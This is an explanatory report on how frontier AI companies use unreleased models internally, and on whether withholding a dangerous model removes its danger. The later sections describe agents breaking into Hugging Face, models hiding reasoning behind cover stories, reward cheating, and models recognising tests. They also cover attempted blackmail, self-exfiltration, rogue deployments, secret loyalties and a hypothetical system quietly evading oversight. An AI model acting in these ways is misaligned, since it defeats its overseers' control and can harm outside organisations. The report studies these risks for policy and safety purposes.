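# Internal use of unreleased AI models and the argument that a dangerous model would not be released

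## What happens to a frontier model before it is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most people first use a model after its release, when the developer makes it available to outsiders as a product, through an interface for programmers, or as a file to download. By then the developer's staff have usually used it for weeks or months to write code, run experiments and sometimes help build its successor. Much of the literature calls this internal use "internal deployment".

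A company can use a model internally without releasing it to the public. This bears on one common reason for putting the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero, the expectation that a company would not release a model it found dangerous. How much internal use matters depends on who can use the model at each point between training and release, and on what restrains it at that point.

### Training and testing

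A model consists mainly of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. During post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

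A model starts taking actions during training, before anyone relies on it for work. Many post-training tasks require it to write and run programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs these programs in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what the code can access. Sandboxes are very important during training because the model is still learning to refuse harmful requests.

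Developers also save copies of a model, called "snapshots", during development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, mentions several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. So before release a model exists in several versions, and some of them will comply with requests that the public version would refuse.

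Testing begins before training ends. At this stage, the model's users are the developer's evaluation teams and some outside testers, including government bodies. When testing for the most dangerous abilities, they often want the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic ran its automated biological-weapons tests on several snapshots and on the helpful-only version, and reported the highest score that any of them reached. OpenAI (2026) ran a test of hacking skill in July 2026 without its production classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous cyber activity in its public products. In a test like that, the developer has to rely on the sandbox to prevent harm that refusals and filters would otherwise block.

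Tests have also become harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

### Use by the developer's own staff

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The users may be the whole company, a few teams or only its leaders, and may include other AI systems. The work ranges from answering a single question to running a large project with little human direction. A model that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction is called an agent.

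Outsiders can't easily know which safeguards are on at this stage. A developer can use a model internally at any point in its safety training, so in principle it could lack any of the protections the public gets. Stix and colleagues expected internal safeguards to be weaker because safeguards often make a model less capable, and because a company's reputation depends more on its customers' experience than on its staff's. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as the right to read the company's research code or change the software that trains its successor. These claims were inferred rather than observed, since developers had published very little about their internal practice as of April 2025.

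Anthropic has said that staff could start using snapshots of its earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested they were ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review during which only a small group could use the model. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might act against the company from inside its own systems. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks, including replaying a week of staff coding requests and testing whether the model would steal its own weights. After research leaders lifted the restriction, safeguards included automated review of the model's transcripts and a mode in the company's coding tool that blocks some risky commands.

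Research, testing and use of a frontier model overlap before its release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. While the model was still in late training, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of it for "provisional internal use and evaluation".

Staff use can be a better test than a dedicated review. The 24-hour review did not catch Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour, which surfaced only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic explained that the worst behaviours were rare, that they tended to appear in long working sessions that automated tests imitate badly, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks a whole company would bring. Anthropic then adjusted the training in response to what it had seen during this ordinary work.

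Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether they include models that outsiders can also use. Under the definition used by Stix and colleagues, a model stops being internally deployed once outsiders gain access, even if staff keep using it as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any model that performs a developer's "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. One of its examples is OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The narrower definition suits questions about models the public cannot use, while the broader one suits questions about what AI does inside a company. The choice also has legal consequences, since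 the European Union's AI Act exempts some research and testing.

### Partners, the public and published weights

Some models next go to selected outsiders. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, and the model kept its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. At this stage a developer relies heavily on choosing its users and may loosen some filters for them. By October 2026, Anthropic had a three-tier access programme that let vetted security professionals use its models with fewer blocking classifiers. Partner access can also be an ordinary commercial service. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview that would apply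 once an initial grant of free use ran out.

After public release, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can use the model. The public version normally has the fullest set of safeguards against misuse: trained refusals, classifiers, usage rules and limits on particular abilities. Alarming test results do not always stop a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The developer can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model later, because the weights stay on computers it controls.

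A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. New users can choose not to run the developer's classifiers, and further training can remove the model's refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot revise their design choices once the weights are public and have limited means of tracing the copies. The weights of many frontier models are never published.

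### Why the strongest model is usually unreleased

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it, tries it out on staff and builds its safeguards. This takes time, and meanwhile the developer is already training the next model. The most capable model in the world is therefore usually one that the public cannot use. However, a developer that has fallen behind may have no internal model as good as a rival's public one.

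How far internal models are ahead of public ones varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Pistillo quotes METR's estimate that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public one. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on the use of AI to develop AI, says that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. If unreleased models follow the same trend, a two-month lead is half a doubling, which means they can reliably complete tasks about 1.4 times as long.

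Commercial motives could lengthen the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Stix and colleagues argued that a model able to do the work of AI researchers might earn a company more by speeding up its own research than by serving customers, and that keeping the model private would also deny it to competitors. They expected a growing number of models to be used only internally. But competition also gives companies a reason to release models, since a company that releases nothing has no new product to sell. Opus 4.6, its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone from internal use to public release in the ordinary way.

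For example, Anthropic first made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026, 42 days before it announced the model on 7 April. The charts in Anthropic's essay have two labels for the model, "Claude Mythos Preview (internal access)" and "Claude Mythos Preview".

For those six weeks, the best Claude model available to the public was well behind the one inside the company. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The 42 days run from an early version of Mythos Preview to its announcement on 7 April, which did not include a general release. Anthropic's staff were not the only users for that whole period, because many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks" by the time it was announced.

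### Not yet released, withheld or internal-only

Models are unreleased for different reasons. In most cases, the developer plans to release the model but has not finished preparing. This was true of Opus 4.7 while Anthropic's staff used versions of it before launch.

In this report, a withheld model is one that the developer has trained but decided not to release because of the danger. Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case, though only a partial one, since partners could use it. Anthropic kept it from general availability largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Withholding need not be permanent or cover a whole line of models. Anthropic said it aimed to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had described a newer model whose powerful capabilities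 led it to release the model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

An internal-only model is a model its developer never intends to release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training runs for several such research models. One of them, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, later drove a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during the July hacking test. Whole companies could work this way. Stix and colleagues observed that Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, would keep every earlier model to itself under that plan.

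Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, because the difference lies in the developer's intentions. On 21 July, for example, OpenAI called the model behind the break-in a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". The difference matters for any safeguard that depends on a release decision. The developer will at some point have to decide whether a model awaiting launch is safe enough to release, and has already made that decision for a withheld model. It never has to do so for an internal-only model, so any check on that model has to come from the rules for training, testing and internal use.

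## Who argues that a dangerous model would simply not be released?

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, made the clearest statements of this argument in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks.

### What LeCun said

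In 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with several people who thought that AI smarter than humans might wipe out humanity. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) reproduces part of what he wrote. He thought the debate was premature because nobody had a believable design for such a system, and he compared worrying about how to control one to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He said engineers would make AI safe by "a process of iterative refinement", as they had with cars and aircraft, and that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not kill everyone. At worst, he said, nobody would find a good way to make the systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

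He gave reporters in Paris a shorter version that June. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted him calling the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous". He said that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He also opposed regulation that would slow research. In another post from 2023, he described governments setting safety standards only once a technology was in wide use, which leaves decisions before that point to its developers.

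LeCun was just as confident in 2026, though he said less about companies holding models back. In June, Alcolea (2026) quoted him in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* as saying that blocking an AI because you think it is dangerous is "medieval obscurantism". This is compatible with what he said in 2023 if he would hold back a system that really was unsafe but thinks the systems of 2026 are safe.

In October LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also asked him about the year's incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about those too, called them "totally preventable", and blamed poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had also blamed the break-in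 on OpenAI's management.

### Others with a low estimate

Many people think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely without relying on this argument. Taylor reported that 58% of the 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale summit in 2023 said AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried". The published results did not include their reasons.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, and said that much of the debate belonged to that genre. If he is right, no company will have to decide whether to withhold a superintelligent model. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, joined LeCun in 2023 to oppose a proposed six-month pause on developing powerful AI. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* describes both men as highly sceptical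 of "AI doomerism". But opposing a pause does not imply a belief that companies would hold back a dangerous model.

Bengio once held a view closer to LeCun's. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he recalled telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find fixes "before it was too late". He now calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed it because it let him carry on with work he loved. His account shows that a leading researcher can hold such a view for years without testing it, though it doesn't show that LeCun is wrong.

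### The argument step by step

Taken literally, LeCun's sentence about deployment implies that the risk is zero, since the worst outcome he allows is an unused system. A commenter in an online discussion of the exchange read it more charitably, as a claim that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop" rather than that there is no threat. Someone who makes this claim accepts that AI could be dangerous and is predicting how people will behave. They also have reason to support tests for dangerous abilities and institutions that can slow development.

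The commenter thought the real dispute was about how much warning there would be, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building AI that it could not make safe. This leaves out a further question, which is what happens to a dangerous model that a company has already built. With that included, the argument has three premises:

1. If a model is dangerous, its developer finds out in time.
2. A developer that finds out withholds the model.
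3. Withholding the model removes the danger.

All three have to be true of every company able to build such a model, because one exception could be enough for a catastrophe. "In time" also has to mean before the model can do serious harm, and staff may start using a model weeks before any decision about release.

LeCun expects plenty of warning about dangerous models because he expects progress to be gradual. In 2023 he called a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, "utterly impossible". He also expects developers to test what they build. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from his years at Meta, he said nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it.

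Developers did get a warning about hacking ability in 2026. Anthropic learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do before offering it to the public. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, which sets out the precautions that different abilities require.

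Hacking is fairly easy to test for, because a model either breaks into the target or fails. It is much harder to test how a model would behave when it believes nobody is watching, since some models appear to recognise tests, as section one described. Developers could also notice a problem without understanding it. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is the cause. The comparison assumes that developers understand very little about their models, which LeCun would dispute. But it identifies a gap in the argument, because a company has to know what a warning means before it can respond well.

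Mythos Preview shows that a company will sometimes withhold a model and give up sales for the sake of safety. Astra is a weaker example. On 1 September OpenAI said that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, but that it would soon release it broadly anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. A restricted release may have been reasonable if the restrictions work, but LeCun predicted a different response, and OpenAI itself judged whether the restrictions were good enough.

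Competition makes withholding harder. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher, Marks, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. One company's refusal may also achieve little if a rival steps in. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That case involved a government contract, so it is only indirect evidence of how companies would treat a dangerous unreleased model.

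A developer also has to believe that its test results show a danger. The results that persuaded Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview might not persuade a company whose leaders share LeCun's view of blocking AI.

The premise that withholding a model removes the danger gets the least attention, perhaps because it sounds obvious. Whether it is true depends on what the developer decides not to do with the model.

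### Not building, not deploying and not releasing

LeCun said "build" in Paris and "deploy" on Twitter, while much of the public debate is about "release". A company can make one of these decisions without making the others.

| Decision | What it prevents | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build the model | Any use of it, by anyone | Use the models it already has |
| Not to deploy the model | Use by customers, and use by staff if "deploy" covers that too | Train the model, test it and keep its weights |
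| Not to release the model | Use by people outside the company | Use it for research, coding and running the company |

Only a decision not to build the model is certain to rule out internal use. "Deploy" can mean just offering a model to customers, or it can include internal deployment too, and it is unclear from LeCun's sentence which he meant. Even in the broader sense, a company that decides not to deploy a model can still train and test it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a promise not to deploy the model would not have prevented it.

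If a company builds a model but withholds it, someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still act against its developer. Not building the model prevents both, but it is the hardest of these decisions to make on good evidence, because the most informative tests need a trained model. The company would have to predict the danger from earlier or smaller models. It could instead stop partway through training or delete the weights afterwards, but by then the model would already have been running programs in the company's sandboxes.

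LeCun's comparison of AI with aircraft further complicates the argument that a dangerous model would not be released. In 2023 he described how engineers develop any new technology: they make a prototype, try it on a small scale, deploy it to a few people, fix the problems and then deploy it more widely. On this account, engineers learn that something is unsafe by building and using it. For a frontier model, the small-scale trial may well be internal use. TIME's editors noted in his interview that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to modern air safety. The aviation industry could survive those crashes and learn from them. LeCun assumes the same will be true of AI, but his critics disagree.

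### LeCun's other reasons

LeCun bases his low estimate partly on companies withholding dangerous models and partly on his view that current AI is too weak to be a threat. He told TIME that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were an "off-ramp" on the road to truly intelligent machines. According to The Decoder, he wrote while still at Meta that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people have already built up.

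Those are large exceptions. Software development is one of AI companies' main uses for their unreleased models. In mathematics, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A system can also do great harm through software without being able to control humanity.

As a further reason, LeCun told TIME that engineers could hard-wire objectives into an AI so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought choosing the guardrails would be manageable, since it resembles writing laws for people. He was proposing a new kind of system. Leong noted that LeCun agreed with many safety researchers that models which write text one piece at a time, as today's language models do, are uncontrollable. But LeCun thought them too weak to matter. In Seoul he was more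 positive about such models, saying that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. Such fine-tuning helps more when a user asks for something harmful than when an agent does something harmful during an ordinary task.

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. He told TIME that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are clever but don't want to dominate. This may well be true, and if so it applies equally to released and unreleased models. But an AI can cause harm without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun himself explained the Hugging Face break-in by saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

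That explanation creates a problem for the argument that a dangerous model would be withheld. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, a lab that keeps a dangerous model to itself may be unable to contain it. He could reply that better engineering would fix this, and perhaps it would. The low estimate would then depend on companies improving their security in time, as well as on their decisions about release.

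### The choice inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 some employees of the leading companies were debating what to do with models they considered too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with these debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills did not name these people or say how many employees held that view, so Mills's report is better evidence that the debates were happening than of how many employees took each side.

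The sources gave two main reasons for concern. The first was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. The second was that monitoring had become less reliable. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than humans would "be able to trick us successfully".

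Employees and others in the field were discussing whether to reserve new frontier models for internal use or stop training new models altogether. Some people imagined the companies keeping their best models to themselves while selling products for business, science and mathematics. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others were unconvinced and wanted training to stop.

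These options differ most if the sources are right that the newest models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Reserving such a model for internal use would keep it away from criminals and careless customers, but it would still be running inside the company that was struggling to contain it, perhaps with access to that company's code. Stopping training would prevent the company from making a more dangerous model, but staff could still use existing models unless the company shut those down too.

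Much of the public reaction was about release. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) collected responses from politicians and activists. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, wrote, "You should not release a technology no one can control." A company could follow that rule and still use the technology internally. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo went further and wanted the companies to "pull the plug".

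An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers "how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That is closer to LeCun's "you just don't build it" than delaying a release would be, though Anthropic only postponed the training.

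In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model called "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It did not say that it was withholding the model because it was dangerous.

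## Which dangers remain when a model is withheld?

Withholding a model can prevent serious harm by keeping it from customers who would misuse it. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, for example, criminals could not open an account and use it to break into operating systems and web browsers. Withholding a model does much less to prevent harm that begins inside the company, some of which can reach people who have never used the model.

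### What withholding prevents

Outsiders can't sign up to use a withheld model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the developer doesn't have to rely on safeguards that hold against every user who tries to get around them. Withholding also stops competitors from copying the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

Release also spreads a model's mistakes. If millions of people and businesses come to rely on one model, a fault that testing missed will turn up in all their work at about the same time. A withheld model's faults stay within one organisation, at least at first. Withholding a model also rules out publishing its weights, which would be irreversible.

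METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that focus on testing a model just before release, but it agrees that such testing can prevent many harms. These include cybercrime by users of a developer's API and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Withholding the model should prevent the same harms more reliably.

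METR objects that these policies treat AI as an ordinary product. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the customer is the person most at risk. A powerful AI can also endanger people who are not customers, simply because a company possesses it or uses it internally. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers and developers must keep under tight security long before anyone deploys them. It names three dangers that testing before release does little or nothing to prevent: theft of the model, misuse by the company's employees, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals.

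### Theft of the weights

A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a bribed employee may be able to copy a withheld model's weights from the developer's computers. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards, as anyone can with published weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists large-scale misuse and automating the thief's own AI research among the things a thief could do with the model.

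METR points out that training is harder to undo than use. If customers or staff are misusing a model, the developer can end their access. But someone could still steal the weights of a model that nobody uses, so the developer has to guard a dangerous model for as long as any copy exists.

Withholding a model could make theft more or less likely. Delaney and colleagues think that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. That seems plausible, since a model with millions of customers has to run on many more machines. Secrecy also helps a little, as METR concedes, because thieves may not know the model exists.

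On the other hand, a thief has more to gain from stealing a withheld model than a public one. Anyone can already use a public model with its safeguards on, so the main benefit of stealing it is removing the safeguards. Stealing a withheld model gives the thief abilities that nobody can buy. Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets if the gap between internal and public models widens.

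A withheld model could also copy its own weights to computers that the company does not control, which researchers call "self-exfiltration". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks companies to protect their critical software from AI systems as well as people if AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly to a catastrophic level. METR wants companies to act sooner, by securing the weights they already have before they develop more powerful models.

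### Misuse by staff and leaders

An employee who wants to do harm may have a better tool than any customer has, because developers keep helpful-only versions of their models for research, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much AI helps people with virology protocols. An employee with access to such a version could ask it to plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen, and most of the victims would be outside the company.

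Kwon and Casper (2026) describe a less direct route to harm in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Some employees can rewrite the standing instructions of an internal system that their colleagues rely on. One of them could make it pursue a harmful goal, either on purpose or by writing the instructions badly.

The people with access also include the company's leaders. METR doubts that the public wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. Stix and colleagues describe such secret control in one of the two threat scenarios in their 2025 primer on internal deployment. In it, a company uses its best models to automate AI research, and the models improve quickly through better software. The company needs little new hardware, so outsiders see nothing unusual. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system.

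A group with access to a withheld model may start with harmless aims and gradually come to seek power, or may intend to take power from the start. With the model's help, they could manipulate public opinion, hack into automated military systems or secretly develop new weapons until they could overthrow an elected government. Stix and colleagues also describe a version in which nobody plots to take power, but governments come to depend on one company's AI for strategic work and political power gradually moves to whoever controls it.

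*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI might make a coup easier. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI workers that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at tasks like hacking, strategy or weapons design.

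A secretly loyal AI would, like a human spy, appear to serve everyone while advancing the interests of one person or group. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually an army might buy robots that secretly served the chief executive.

Withholding a model prevents part of this danger. Loyal AI can replace soldiers and officials only if armies and governments use it, which they cannot do if the model never leaves its developer. But a government may have access to a model that the public does not. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, cite reports that the US National Security Agency uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. A withheld model could also pass a secret loyalty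 to a successor that the company sells.

Withholding a model helps to create the danger of exclusive access. A small group with sole use of a model that excels at hacking could take over military robots that run on someone else's AI. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the group might not need to control a whole army. They recommend that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties. A company that withholds a model to keep it from criminals does the opposite. It could compromise by giving access to vetted outsiders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though the role of Anthropic's partners was to fix software, not to monitor Anthropic.

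It is very unclear how likely any of this is. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power, and all three of their risk factors require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. The evidence for secret loyalties is more concrete. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models so that auditors who can only question the model will miss them. The paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This falls far short of a coup, but it came to light in a model that outsiders could use, and they would have had much less chance of noticing it in a withheld one.

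### Misaligned agents in company operations

Theft and misuse usually need a person with bad intentions, but an agent can do harm without one. A company gives the agent a task and the passwords and permissions to carry it out. If training left the agent with a goal or habit the company did not intend, it may use that access for something the company would not have approved. The harm reaches outsiders if the agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent could also leak private data or put a flaw into software the company sells.

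Pistillo and colleagues compare such an agent to a disloyal or careless employee. The US government defines an insider threat by authorised access and harmful action, including unintended harm. Under that definition, nobody has to settle what a model "wants" before treating it as a risk. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, covertly used restricted tools and tried to disable oversight. Researchers designed many of these settings to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave the same way in real use.

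METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides some outside evidence on the agents that AI companies use internally. METR studied four companies and asked whether their agents might try to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working although no person knows about it or has approved it, and whether they could succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. This is fairly reassuring about early 2026, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

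In the other threat scenario in their primer, Stix and colleagues describe how a problem like this could grow until people lost control. A company tells a highly capable system to improve its AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third. The developers are impressed and give it more resources and freedom. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments about its objective start to slow it down, and it gets better results when it quietly works around them. Each success reinforces the habit of evading people and acquiring resources. Eventually the system has copies and permissions throughout the company, and it can launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure before anyone can stop it.

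Several steps in this story are guesses. The company would have to keep rewarding evasion without noticing, and the system would have to hide its behaviour for a long time. In 2026, people told Mills that advanced models cheat to earn rewards and sometimes disguise their reasoning, which makes the early steps more believable. But cheating on a task is very different from taking over a company, and their accounts do not show that one leads to the other.

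### A model that helps build its successors

A fault in a withheld model can also reach the public through another model. Developers use internal models to write training code, produce training data, design tests and score the answers of models in training. If a model used for scoring tends to accept answers that cheat, it will reward its successor for cheating. If it also helps write the successor's safety tests, those tests may miss the problem, and the company could release the successor without knowing about it.

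Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the term "misalignment cycle" for several generations of models that each inherit faults from the models that built them. Each generation is more capable than the last, so an inherited fault can do more damage. The cycle could begin while people still direct most of the research, because a model only needs to influence how its successor is trained or tested.

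Current tests are not reliable enough to break the cycle, though better ones could. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Tests that can miss a fault researchers created on purpose could also miss one that nobody knows about.

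However, faults do not necessarily accumulate, because developers change their training methods between generations and correct some of the faults they find, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Faults build up only if models pass them on faster than developers catch them. Pistillo and colleagues present this cycle as a possibility they have not yet observed.

Faster research would leave less time to catch faults. Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed-up with a hypothetical calculation. They start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a year later developers need a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. If an internal system raised this to nine times a year, efficiency would triple in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but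 progress would only be twice as fast. The calculation also holds the speed-up constant, although they expect each improved system to add to it.

Kwon and Casper write that internal deployment is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it." Companies use their most capable internal models to speed up research and improve training methods, and this work determines which models they can release later and how soon. A withheld model may therefore have already shaped a later model by the time the company decides whether to release the later one.

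A withheld model's influence on its successor can be good. For example, it might find a flaw in the successor's training that people had missed. Kwon and Casper are mainly worried about accountability. Developers often fix problems that people find in a released model, but outsiders cannot scrutinise the internal choices that determine what comes next.

Companies could also use a withheld model to build products. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while only 20% expected companies to release them to the public. One researcher predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it private and distil it into the cheaper models that it sells. Some of the large model's faults could carry over to the models customers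 use, although the company would have a chance to test those models first.

### Is internal use safer than release?

These dangers may all be much smaller inside a company, where the developer can vet its staff, record what its agents do and switch a model off without disrupting any customers. In 2025 Anthropic made a detailed case of this kind, arguing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, in both internal and external use (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Companies now have much more capable models, and Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on what a model cannot do are the most likely to fail as models improve.

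Limiting access to a small number of vetted users mainly reduces misuse by individuals, because a company's staff will include fewer would-be attackers than millions of anonymous customers. But vetting employees does not make an agent any less misaligned, and it offers little protection against the company's leaders, who control the vetting. A concentration of power is also more dangerous when fewer people have access.

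As Kwon and Casper explain, a company that trusts its users may accept weaker safeguards. A withheld model has fewer potential attackers, but each would then have a more dangerous tool. There would probably still be less misuse overall than if the model were released publicly without safeguards. The comparison with a well-protected public release is much closer, especially for harms that a single person could cause.

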